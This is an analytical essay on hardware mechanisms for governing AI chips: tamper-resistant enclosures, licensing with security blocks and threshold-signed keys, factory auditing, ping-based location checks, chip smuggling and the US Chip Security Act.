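The protective layer could be placed between the chip and its cooler, but it would then have to conduct heat extremely well. The temperature difference across it is Pt/(kA), where P is the power, t the thickness, k the thermal conductivity and A the area. Suppose 1,200 watts leave a chip of 16 square centimetres through a layer 0.1 millimetres thick. If the layer is plastic film, with a conductivity of about 0.2 watts per metre per kelvin, the difference is 375 degrees. If it is aluminium nitride, a ceramic with a conductivity of about 170, the difference is less than half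 a degree. The flexible plastic meshes that protect security modules are therefore unsuitable here, but a ceramic layer with embedded tracks might work.

The other option is to put the cooler inside the enclosure, so air or liquid has to cross the boundary. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal foam that leaves no straight path for a probe. Liquid is easier to manage. If water warms by 10 degrees as it passes, one accelerator needs about 1.7 litres a minute, which fits through a narrow tube. A rack of 72 needs about two litres a second. A closed loop inside the enclosure could transfer its heat through a solid wall to a loop outside, so that no pipe would run from outside to the chips.

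Power cables also have to cross the boundary. A 1,200-watt accelerator with a 48-volt supply draws 25 amperes, so the cables are thick. They could carry a voltage disturbance into the enclosure. The designer should therefore put the final voltage regulators and some energy storage inside, to smooth out a disturbance before it reaches the chip. This would make the cheap attacks on the RP2350 and Xbox One much harder to repeat, because those attackers could reach the chip's supply directly.

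Data cables leave the enclosure through further openings, and an attacker can attach an interposer to any of these cables. If each accelerator has its own small enclosure, all the NVLink traffic travels outside and needs encryption. An enclosure around a whole rack contains most of this traffic, so only the slower network links need encryption.

### Servicing and false alarms

Larger enclosures are also easier to design, since they can follow the standard dimensions of a tray or rack instead of fitting closely around one model of chip. However, technicians would have to open them more often. At the fault rate Meta reported, about 9% of accelerators a year, a sealed server of eight would have a 53% chance of at least one fault in its first year, and a rack of 72 would have six or seven faults.

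Manufacturers could include spare accelerators and never open the enclosure to replace failed ones. After five years, about 45 of 72 accelerators would still work if every fault were permanent, and about 62 if only a third were. Petrie and Aarne think spares would suit racks like the NVL72, in which accelerators communicate through central switches. Google's chips, by contrast, form a grid in which one dead chip disrupts the routes between others.

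A large enclosure also has to be stronger, because one breach gives access to everything inside. Petrie's attacker with $1 billion can spend up to $100,000 on each of 10,000 accelerators. Breaching an enclosure would exceed that budget only if it cost more than $100,000 for an enclosure with one accelerator, $800,000 for one with eight and $7.2 million for one with 72. A larger enclosure also has more surface where the attacker can look for a gap.

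The secure boundary can enclose a whole building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* recommends shielded racks, entrances that admit one person at a time and rooms built to the standards for classified information. These measures protect AI models from thieves, but they cannot protect an authorisation check from the operator who controls the building unless outside inspectors are present.

False alarms are harmless if the only response is to call an inspector, but not if the enclosure destroys the chip. Suppose each accelerator has its own enclosure, which raises a false alarm once in 100 years on average. An owner of 10,000 accelerators would lose about 100 of them a year, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. To reduce the loss to ten a year, each enclosure would have to average 1,000 years between false alarms. To be 99% confident of this, testers would need about 4,600 enclosure-years without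 a false alarm, for example by running 4,600 enclosures for a year.

Petrie and Aarne propose a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot prevent it by disabling one. However, ten such sensors would raise about ten times as many false alarms as one. Requiring two sensors to detect tampering before the enclosure responded would eliminate most false alarms, but an attacker would then have to disable only nine sensors instead of ten. This seems worthwhile only if the sensors differ enough that no single method can disable them all.

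A graded response would also reduce the damage. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* describes a prototype for military electronics that can distinguish two normal environments from four kinds of physical attack. The prototype has several levels of response and can recover after an alarm. An accelerator could likewise stop at a doubtful signal and wait for a new licence, and disable itself only when several sensors indicated a breach. But an attacker would look for intrusions that trigger only the milder response, and a detector may not recognise kinds of attack it wasn't trained on.

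### Prototypes and estimates

Most work on enclosures for accelerators is at an early stage. TamperSec, a start-up, is developing enclosures that it says prevent even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, but this claim comes from a hiring notice by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong rather than a test report. An enclosure that keeps ion beams away from the chip does prevent such changes, so its security depends mainly on whether an attacker can open it without triggering a response.

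Götte and Scheuermann designed an inertial hardware security module, in which a protective mesh rotates quickly around the electronics. An attacker would have to stop the mesh to tamper with it, and a motion sensor detects any change in speed. Their prototype used a sensor chip made for cars. Because the mesh moves, it can be coarser than a fixed one and could leave gaps for cooling air. But a data centre that protected 10,000 accelerators this way would have to maintain thousands of motors, which would probably fail more often than fixed covers.

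Petrie and Aarne proposed a programme costing $10 million to $100 million to produce a working flexHEG. It would start with an enclosure that reveals tampering but does not respond to it, which they thought could be ready for deployment in one to three years. They estimated that adapting existing methods such as seals and cameras would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that designing an open guarantee processor would take 10 to 40. A separate project, perhaps run by governments with access to secret research, would develop an enclosure that could withstand attacks by an openly hostile state. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple recommend that the US government fund an open research programme.

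The most recent estimate is in the agenda that Gekker and colleagues published in July 2026, based on the views of more than 20 experts. The agenda ranks a "secure weight module" eighth in importance among priorities for AI security. The module is an accelerator sealed in tamper-resistant hardware that stores a model's weights (its learned numbers) and performs only a few permitted operations. Gekker and colleagues cite leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect a complete module to be several years from production.

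Gekker and colleagues think this is substantially harder than building existing security modules, which contain much simpler chips. The comparison with flexHEG is imperfect because their module protects a company's model from thieves, so the company has good reason to maintain it. An authorisation check has to work even when the chip's owner wants it to fail. But a few breaches of authorisation checks are tolerable, whereas a single breach is enough to steal a model. Some of the authors work for a firm that sells security testing to AI companies, and they disclose that the paper's recommendations could benefit the firm. This is a reason to be cautious about the ranking, but less so about the estimate, since they acknowledge how much work remains.

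### One hardened module or many small checks

Ansari prefers the sealed processor for international verification, while Petrie has worked on both sealed processors and security blocks. Auditors can inspect one open-source processor more easily than thousands of blocks scattered through a secret chip layout. Engineers can also adapt the sealed processor to different accelerators, and perhaps add it to existing ones. Security blocks, however, need no battery, special cooling or sealed casing, and technicians can replace a server's other parts without disturbing them.

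A simple model can compare their costs to an attacker, assuming an accelerator costs $30,000. In the first design, a guarantee processor sits inside an enclosure. Opening the enclosure costs $20,000 and succeeds half the time, and a failed attempt destroys the chip. Once the enclosure is open, one $100 edit defeats the guarantee processor. The second design has no enclosure but has 1,000 security blocks. Each block takes one $100 edit to defeat, and one edit in 10,000 ruins the chip. The third design puts the same blocks inside the enclosure. The table gives the average cost of each unlocked accelerator, including the chips that the attacker destroys.

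| Situation | Enclosure with one module | 1,000 blocks, no enclosure | 1,000 blocks in an enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | $100,000 | $138,000 | $216,000 |
| A reliable way to open the enclosure for $1,000 | $31,000 | $138,000 | $139,000 |
| One edit that disables every block | $100,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| A stolen key that signs valid licences | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

The dollar figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Without a shortcut, defeating the combination costs an attacker roughly the sum of what each defence would cost to defeat alone. The greater benefit is that an attacker who finds a shortcut through one defence must still defeat the other. The enclosure and the blocks are also unlikely to share a flaw, because the enclosure is a casing with sensors and the blocks are digital circuits.

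The combination has another advantage not shown in the table. If the blocks on a chip share a power supply, repeated voltage disturbances might unlock all of them within minutes. An enclosure with its own voltage regulators would protect that supply, so an attacker would have to open the enclosure first. The blocks would make a breach less valuable, since a state that could open enclosures would still have to make a thousand edits to each chip.

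The two parts have to remain independent for this to work. Each block should verify the authoriser's signature directly, and the guarantee processor should only be able to impose additional conditions. If the processor instead collected one licence from the authoriser and approved all the blocks itself, the system would need less data and fewer signatures, but an attacker who controlled the processor could approve the blocks without editing any of them.

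No arrangement of circuits and casings helps in the case described in the last row of the table. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* objects that kill switches "create single points of failure". Spreading the authorisation check over many blocks means that no one circuit is a single point of failure, but a signing key shared by the blocks still is.

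## Licence keys, chip production and the risk to the owner

A thief with the authoriser's private key can license every chip that has the matching public key, without editing any circuits. The theft is also hard to reverse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* relies on revocation, the usual way to retire a stolen key, but a revocation reaches a security block only if the chip's owner passes it on. The authoriser also cannot replace the public key in Petrie's blocks, because it is permanent. A designer could add a spare public key and an antifuse that retires the old one, but an owner who benefits from the theft would not burn the antifuse.

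### Storing and using the key

Petrie recommends keeping signing keys in hardware security modules, which generate the private key internally and never release it. An ordinary computer sends the module a nonce, and the module returns a signed licence. An attacker who takes over that computer can request licences until the authoriser notices, but cannot copy the key. A daily limit on licences, enforced by the module, would cap the damage.

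The number of blocks makes this harder, because a million chips with 10,000 blocks each need about 231,000 signatures a second. Petrie does not discuss the problem, but a hash tree, a standard cryptographic construction, would largely solve it. The owner hashes one chip's nonces in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one 32-byte value remains. The authoriser signs only that value. Each block receives the signature and the 14 hashes it needs to confirm that its nonce went into the tree. This reduces the load to about 23 signatures a second.

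Blocks would have to reject trees with more than 14 levels, or an owner could hide the nonces of unlicensed chips in a larger tree. A 14-level tree holds 16,384 nonces, so a chip should have close to that many blocks. If it had only 10,000, the owner could fill the empty places with nonces from a second chip.

### Three signatures out of five

A module does not stop an insider who has permission to use it. Petrie therefore suggests a quorum, in which several independent parties have to cooperate to issue a licence. Suppose five agencies each hold a share of the signing key. Threshold cryptography lets any three of them sign without assembling the full key, and the blocks need no changes. The agencies have to generate the key jointly, because an agency that created it alone and handed out the shares could keep a copy.

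Schnorr signatures are easier to split among several agencies than the ECDSA signatures Petrie uses. Part of a Schnorr signature is s = k + ed, where d is the private key, k is a secret random number and e is a hash. The agencies can compute their parts separately and add them up with fixed weights. In ECDSA, s = (e + rd)/k, where r is a public number derived from k. The agencies would need a more complicated exchange of messages to divide by k, because none of them may know it. It would be simpler to wire five public keys into each block and require three separate signatures. Checking three signatures would take three times as long as checking one, but still well under a tenth of a second.

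The table assumes that each share has a 5% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being permanently lost over the life of the scheme, and that all these events are independent. A single undivided key would have the same 5% chance of each.

| Shares needed to sign | Chance that a thief can sign | Losses that stop every chip | Chance of that many losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 5 | 1 in 3.2 million |
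| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 4 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 33,000 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 | 23% |

Requiring three of five reduces both risks to about a fortieth of what they are for a single key. The benefit depends on the agencies being independent. If all five bought the same model of security module, and it had a 1% chance of a flaw that exposed its keys, theft through that flaw would be far more likely than theft through three separate burglaries. And if three of the agencies belonged to one government, that government could order them to sign.

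### Separate keys for separate batches

Petrie also proposes a different key for each batch of chips. Because the public key is part of the printed circuit, each new key requires at least one new photomask. For a million chips, limiting the damage from one stolen key to 10,000 chips would take 100 keys. This helps only if the authoriser stores the keys separately, since a thief who broke into a common store would take them all.

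Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest giving each customer a random selection of devices, so that nobody can predictably buy up a compromised batch. Random allocation would also strengthen batch keys, because an owner of 10,000 of the million chips would have only about 100 from any one batch and would have to collect the rest of that batch second-hand.

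### When legitimate chips stop

If every copy of the signing key disappeared, every chip that relied on it would stop when its allowance ran out, and nobody could restart it. At $30,000 each, a million accelerators are worth $30 billion, so a hostile state might prefer destroying the key to stealing it. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places and strict physical access controls, but each backup of a complete key is another target for a thief. With a quorum, each agency can back up its own share without creating a complete copy of the key.

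A broken connection is less serious if licences last for days, and owners could also renew early. A chip with a seven-day allowance that renews every day always has at least six days in reserve. Each licence should then top the allowance up to seven days. In Petrie's design each licence instead adds a fixed amount, so an owner who received a seven-day licence every day would have about six months of use stored after one month.

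Chips could also slow down instead of stopping when a licence expires. Under the RAND version of offline licensing, as Ansari describes it, an accelerator drops to 1% of its normal performance. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators would then have the computing power of 100, which might keep a few essential services running but would be of little use for frontier training.

### Alterations at the factory

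An attacker who can change the design or the photomasks does not need the key. They might replace the public key with their own, or hold every block's enable signal on. Every block of every chip made from those masks would then contain the alteration.

A subtler change could weaken the random number generator so that it produced only 2³² different nonces, about 4.3 billion. An owner of 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would receive 200 million licences a day if each block received two. After about 100 days, that owner would have a licence for 99% of all possible nonces and would hardly need the authoriser again. The owner could reuse licences because a licence in Petrie's main design is valid on any block that produces the same nonce. Adding the identities of the chip and the block to the signed message would prevent most of this reuse, but the manufacturer would have to write the chip's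 identity into permanent memory.

To counter factory attacks, Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the task into three parts: confirming that the chip matches the layout, that the layout matches the circuit description, and that the description contains no backdoor. Inspectors also have to confirm that the security circuit controls the chip and is not a decoy.

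To compare a chip with its layout, a laboratory removes the layers one by one and photographs each with an electron microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. The laboratory can save time by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer and working in parallel. To check the layout itself, inspectors can reconstruct the circuit from it or rerun the software that produced it. The software may give a slightly different result each time, and running it for a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

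Finding a backdoor in the description is probably the hardest part. Formal verification could help, but it takes a lot of work and is hard to apply to complex designs, which is a reason to prefer small security blocks to a guarantee processor.

### What imaging can see

In 2023, German and Belgian researchers tested whether imaging could detect differences between a chip and its layout. They made 40 small changes to the design files of four chips, which had been manufactured on processes from 90 down to 28 nanometres, so that the files no longer matched the chips. Their method found 37 of the changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, the most advanced of the four but several generations older than an H100. The method also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million circuit cells.

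At that rate, 10,000 signature blocks would produce tens of thousands of false alarms. Comparing the blocks would help inspectors tell these from real changes, since a speck of dust affects one block while a change in the common design appears at the same place in all of them. Inspectors could not make this comparison for circuits that occur only once, such as a shared reset signal.

Some changes barely show in such images. In 2013, researchers showed that an attacker could weaken a random number generator by changing only the doping (the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves), without altering the wiring. Others later showed that an electron microscope can reveal these changes, but only with additional work on the transistor layer.

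### How many chips to examine

If a fraction f of the chips is altered, the chance that n random samples include none of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, inspectors must sample at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) chips, which is 299 when 1% of chips are altered.

| Share of chips altered | How often imaging sees the change | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | Always | 1 |
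| 10% | Always | 29 |
| 1% | Always | 299 |
| 1% | Half the time, at random | 598 |
| 0.05% | Always | About 6,000 |
| Any share | Never | No number is enough |

Occasional misses are therefore a much smaller problem than a kind of change the method cannot detect. The first good image would expose an attacker who altered the masks for all production, so an attacker has a reason to alter only some chips. Petrie's threshold of 10,000 chips is 1% of a production run of a million, and 299 samples would cost about $9 million in destroyed accelerators, plus the laboratory work. Among 20 million chips, 10,000 is 0.05%, and the larger sample needed would cost about $180 million.

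Aarne and Petrie propose testing one finished device in 1,000. They calculate that an attacker who slipped in 1,000 altered devices would have a 63% chance of being caught. For 10,000 altered devices, the chance rises above 99.99%. But they would allow inspectors to do the expensive imaging on only part of the sample. If inspectors imaged only a tenth of it, the chance of catching an attacker with 10,000 altered devices would fall to 63%.

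The arithmetic holds only if the attacker cannot influence which chips the inspectors choose or swap those chips on the way to the laboratory. Aarne and Petrie would therefore place representatives of rival blocs in the factory, ship devices in tamper-evident packaging and assign chips to testing facilities at random. They think even an imperfect version of this process would make production harder to attack than other parts of the system. That seems plausible for a small guarantee processor made in a dedicated facility, but security blocks are part of the accelerator itself, so a company like Nvidia would have to open its most valuable designs, and its manufacturer's production lines, to foreign inspectors.

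### Nvidia's objection

Even a flawless authorisation check creates a risk for the owner, who depends on somebody else's permission. In August 2025, Nvidia argued that kill switches and backdoors would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* identifies the author as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia the week before over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chips, and American legislators were proposing compulsory location checks.

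Reber argues that a switch in hardware is a permanent flaw outside the user's control. He distinguishes it from a phone's remote-wipe feature, which is optional software that the owner controls. Good security, in his view, uses several layers so that no single weakness can shut down a system. He also points out that Nvidia's chips are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, where an unexpected stop could be dangerous.

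His precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government obtain the keys. NVIDIA says that researchers found fundamental flaws that malicious parties could exploit, and that the existence of a backdoor undermined users' confidence.

The history of Clipper supports only part of this argument. The best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories published in 1994, let users keep the strong encryption while preventing the government from obtaining their keys. It did not let outsiders read messages. The field that identified the key had a checksum of only 16 bits, so a user needed about 65,000 attempts to find a fake field that the chip would accept. For designers of authorisation checks, Clipper is mainly a warning that owners will find a weak check. The loss of confidence is more relevant to Nvidia's case. The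 government split each chip's key between two of its own agencies, which did little to reassure critics, especially abroad.

Reber is right that the signing key is a single point of failure. A thief could use it to make extra licences, which keep chips running, but not to turn chips off. To stop the chips, an attacker would have to destroy the key, block the delivery of licences or take control of the authoriser's decisions. Nvidia's firmware-signing key is also a central weakness, since malicious firmware signed with it could disable an H100. But an owner can refuse a firmware update, whereas a licence expires if the owner does nothing.

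Nvidia has since changed its position on location tracking but not on kill switches. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, Nvidia announced in late 2026 that some cloud providers outside the United States must use its location-tracking technology.

### Do open designs answer it?

In an essay for the think tank IFP, Ammann and Dalrymple recommend an open research programme, which would let independent experts look for backdoors. They also stress that owners would not have to send sensitive data to anyone else.

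Openness helps against hidden functions, but people can still miss a weakness when they read an open standard. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. They recommend that countries that distrust one another design the system together and justify each choice. Openness also doesn't protect the owner from the switch's declared function, which is to stop the chip when the authoriser withholds a licence.

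Limiting which chips have the check would address Reber's examples better. Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement only on specialised AI chips, not personal devices. However, a hospital that rented computing power from a data centre would still depend on the authoriser.

### Could the nonces carry data out?

Petrie requires that security blocks not secretly send out data or manipulate computations. The simplest safeguard is to connect each block only to the data it needs. But a block that routes packets has some access to the data passing through it, and an altered block could hide that data in its nonces.

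With 10,000 blocks and two rounds of licences a day, each chip exports 320 kilobytes of nonces daily, or 3.2 gigabytes for 10,000 chips. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about ten months to leak through these nonces, and a 256-bit encryption key would fit into two of them. An isolated site that protects state secrets could reasonably refuse to export them.

The hash tree would remove most of this risk. The owner builds the tree on a separate computer and sends out only the final 32 bytes for each chip. If the owner also adds their own random number to the tree, an altered block cannot predict or control the result. The block could still signal through the timing of its requests, so the owner should send them on a fixed schedule. For isolated sites, this seems better than asking owners to trust the blocks, though it adds to every block a circuit that could itself contain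 a flaw.

### Whose permission?

Ansari considers the main objection to remotely disabling chips political. A few chip-producing states, above all the United States, would control infrastructure that importing states depend on. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off a reactor remotely. He quotes Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), who concede in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that fully automatic compliance checks on the device are "unlikely to be feasible", partly because states would see them as violating their sovereignty.

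The proposed remedy is to require approval from all or a majority of a group of governments. The arithmetic is the same as for the five agencies, because a refusal has the same effect as a lost share. With five governments, any one of them can stop a chip if all must sign, but it takes three refusals if only three must sign.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that chips accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that nobody's chips would stop unless all of those states agreed. An importing state could then keep its chips running as long as one state in the group was willing to license them. But one lenient government could license whatever it liked, and a thief would need only one of the keys.

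No voting rule removes this conflict. If a state can always license its own chips, other states cannot cut it off, but they cannot restrain it either. A state with one vote of five has some influence but can be outvoted. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto, and acknowledge that the most risk-tolerant member would then decide how strict new rules could be. To prevent deadlock, they would require every approver to sign a change to the rules but let a majority extend the existing rules.

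They would also consider a guaranteed minimum of chip use that no government could withdraw, such as running small clusters with limited network connections or using models already confirmed as safe. This would reduce the harm to an importing state that fell out with the others. Security blocks could not provide this guarantee alone because they only count operations.

The system for sharing authority is less developed than the circuits. Ansari knows of no prototype and leaves open who would choose the signatories and what should happen when one does not respond. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one state secretly found a way around the checks, it could withhold its signature from any repair and become the only one free of the rules. They concede that this could make such an agreement unacceptable to many key states.

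## Deployment: existing chips, time and law

Unlike a firmware update, a check built into silicon can only be added in a new generation of chips. Accelerators sold before then will keep working without a licence for as long as they last.

In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as products or working prototypes, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear route to being built. The table sorts the main designs by what somebody would have to replace.

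| What has to change | Designs | Ansari's rating | Published estimate of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware of existing accelerators | Offline licensing, location checks in software | Near-term | For licensing, three months to a proof of concept and up to a year to deployment (Petrie) |
| Server, network card or casing | Safety modules in enclosures | Requires R&D | One to three years for an enclosure that only reveals tampering (Petrie and Aarne) |
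| The accelerator itself | Security blocks, metering circuits | Requires R&D | 18 months to four years, then about four more for wide deployment (CNAS) |
| The approval process | Licences that several governments must sign | Speculative | None |

The ratings depend on the attacker. Ansari considers licensing near-term if it builds on the attestation hardware that companies already sell, but thinks it requires R&D if it has to withstand a state with physical access. He based the ratings on published work and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Some of that work is already out of date. For example, he placed attestation of AI workloads in the third class partly because confidential computing did not yet cover several accelerators at once. Nvidia's Blackwell servers now support this.

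A new server does little to control old accelerators, because the owner can take them out and run them in an ordinary server. Component binding has the same limitation unless the accelerators at least get new firmware.

### How quickly new chips replace old ones

Suppose every accelerator sold after a certain date has a new mechanism, no older ones are retired, and the computing power of all installed accelerators grows by a factor g each year. After t years, the older accelerators provide 1/gᵗ of the total computing power, so the share with the mechanism is 1 − 1/gᵗ. The growth rates in the table are illustrative.

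| Yearly growth in installed computing power | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% | 56% | 80% |
| 2 times | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 3 times | 67% | 89% | 99% |

The four-year estimate for wide deployment is therefore reasonable if computing power at least doubles each year. Retiring old accelerators makes little difference at that rate. If a tenth of them failed each year, the share of computing power with the mechanism would be 96% after four years instead of 94%. Incomplete adoption matters more. If the chip makers that adopted the mechanism supplied only two-thirds of new computing power, the share would be about 63% after four years and could never exceed two-thirds.

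The mechanism can begin to spread only when the first chips with it go on sale. If development started in January 2027 and took between 18 months and four years, sales would begin between mid-2028 and January 2031. If total computing power doubled each year, chips with the mechanism would provide 94% of it four years after sales began, between mid-2032 and January 2035.

The delay also increases the computing power that never gets the mechanism. At the same growth rate, accelerators without it would have nearly three times today's total computing power after 18 months, and 16 times after four years. A regulator who wants to cover most frontier training might accept this, since newer chips will do most of that work. But an attacker who needs 10,000 accelerators could buy old ones instead of defeating the checks on new ones.

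Firmware could cover part of the gap. If the owners of 80% of the old computing power installed a licence check, the unchecked share of computing power would be 5% instead of 25% two years after the new chips went on sale. The remaining 5% would probably include the accelerators that smugglers hold.

Governments can demand changes to chips because only a few companies, chiefly TSMC, Samsung and Intel, can manufacture the most advanced ones. Ansari thinks this concentration may last about as long as the mechanisms take to develop and spread, which he sees as a further deadline. The assessments he cites of China's progress differ widely. One puts China's independence in chips years or decades away, while another describes Chinese designs as close to recent Western ones. He also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's own chip development.

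### What a location check locates

Governments could have location checks much sooner than checks in silicon. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the accelerator a nonce, the accelerator signs it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares the idea to Apple's Find My function, but the ping method does not rely on the device to report its own position. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds comes from at most 1,500 kilometres away. An accelerator in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

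The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and a calculation using that speed would place the same accelerator within 1,000 kilometres of the server. But an owner with a fast radio link could reply from further away. The safe calculation uses the full speed of light, which gives a larger circle, so the authority needs servers near the places it wants to check. Brass and Aarne, whose analysis Ansari cites, estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

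The signature proves where the private key is, so it proves where the accelerator is only if the key cannot leave the accelerator. An owner who copied the key could ship the accelerator elsewhere and use a cheap computer in an approved data centre to answer every ping with the copied key. If the key were in a separate controller on the mainboard, the owner could leave the controller behind without having to copy the key.

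A smuggler would need to read the key and keep the accelerator working. A method like the antifuse readout of the RP2350 would not be enough, because it disables the chip. If an attack on accelerators were as fast as TEE.fail, which takes 15 minutes, one person could extract 10,000 keys in 2,500 hours, or little more than a year of work. Ansari therefore rates software location checks as near-term but says that versions with strong tamper resistance require R&D.

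A location check could also become a condition for a licence. Ansari describes a proposal by Brass and Aarne for "region locking", in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify where it is. With Petrie's security blocks, the authoriser would issue licences only after a successful ping. The blocks in his main design hold no private key, so another circuit would have to answer the ping. The authoriser would also need proof that the reply and the blocks' nonces came from the same chip. Otherwise an owner could let an approved accelerator answer the ping while submitting nonces from a smuggled one.

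### Smuggling and the cost of finding it

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is 45 times Petrie's threshold of 10,000, and about 2% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted worldwide. The estimate is uncertain because it includes undetected smuggling. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that it matters greatly whether 50% or 90% of smuggling remains hidden. For the same number of detected chips, the total would be five times as large at 90% as at 50%.

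Nvidia called the diversion that authorities and journalists had found "insignificant" compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). One alleged case would be hard to describe that way. El Español cites a Reuters report that a former director of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, helped to send Chinese firms at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, or about 250,000 accelerators at $30,000 each. The allegation is unproven, and Megaspeed says it complies with export controls.

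Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET compared five ways to find out where chips are: in-person inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes the ping method. Only in-person inspections and ping-based checks met all four of their criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks did.

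The CSET researchers still see serious limitations in ping-based checks. Feldgoise says that location checks give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money evading them, but that nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter. The cost advantage also depends on the keys staying in the chips.

A missing reply is ambiguous too, since the accelerator could be smuggled, broken or in storage. At the fault rate Meta reported, an operator with 100,000 accelerators might have up to 9,000 faults a year. A smuggler who moved 500 accelerators could claim they had failed, unless an inspector asked to see them. CSET recommends inspections for this kind of follow-up. Neither method would detect a Chinese company that rents accelerators in an approved foreign data centre, a practice that The Standard describes as a growing way around the export rules.

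### Nvidia's own location software

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed a bill to make location checks compulsory and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill who used to design chips, told MIT Technology Review that November that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). He added that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not answer requests to confirm it.

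Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection is weak evidence by itself, but Nvidia's later actions support it. The company introduced software called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 to help customers monitor their accelerators, and confirmed to Reuters that it could show which country the accelerators were in. Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) to use the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will use it to verify the identity and location of hardware during US government inspections, and will also send its own inspectors after delivery.

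Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 accelerators, or about 0.5% of Koopmanschap and Barten's worldwide count. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who do not comply. The software shows that tracking accelerators is feasible when the customer cooperates, but not that it would work against an owner who tampers with them. The industry association could therefore still be right that the technology is untested for its main purpose.

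### The Chip Security Act

The bill the association opposed is the Chip Security Act. The version drafted for introduction in May 2025 defined a chip security mechanism only as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a revised version on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by a vote of 42 to 0 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

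The revised definition keeps the original words and adds examples. Companies could use inspections, sworn statements or ping-based checks, and the Commerce Department would decide which to accept. A company might therefore comply without changing its chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises the bill for requiring only "periodic" inspections, because an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but quotes the committee's text at length and compares its deadlines with those of the 2025 version. The last column of the table assumes that the Act becomes law in December 2026 with the committee's deadlines.

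| Step | Version of May 2025 | Version of March 2026 | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year | December 2027 |
| Companies must report suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if it finds them appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment | December 2030 |

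If Commerce waited until the last date to require a check in silicon, wide deployment would take until about the end of 2034. The requirement applies only to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it would not cover accelerators sold within the United States. It also appears not to cover accelerators already installed elsewhere unless they change hands.

Congress is likely to pass the Act as part of the annual defence bill, but as of 4 December 2026 it was not law. In November, the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's defence bill already included the Act, while Newsroom America described it as only under consideration. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to include the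 Act with minimal changes. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December.

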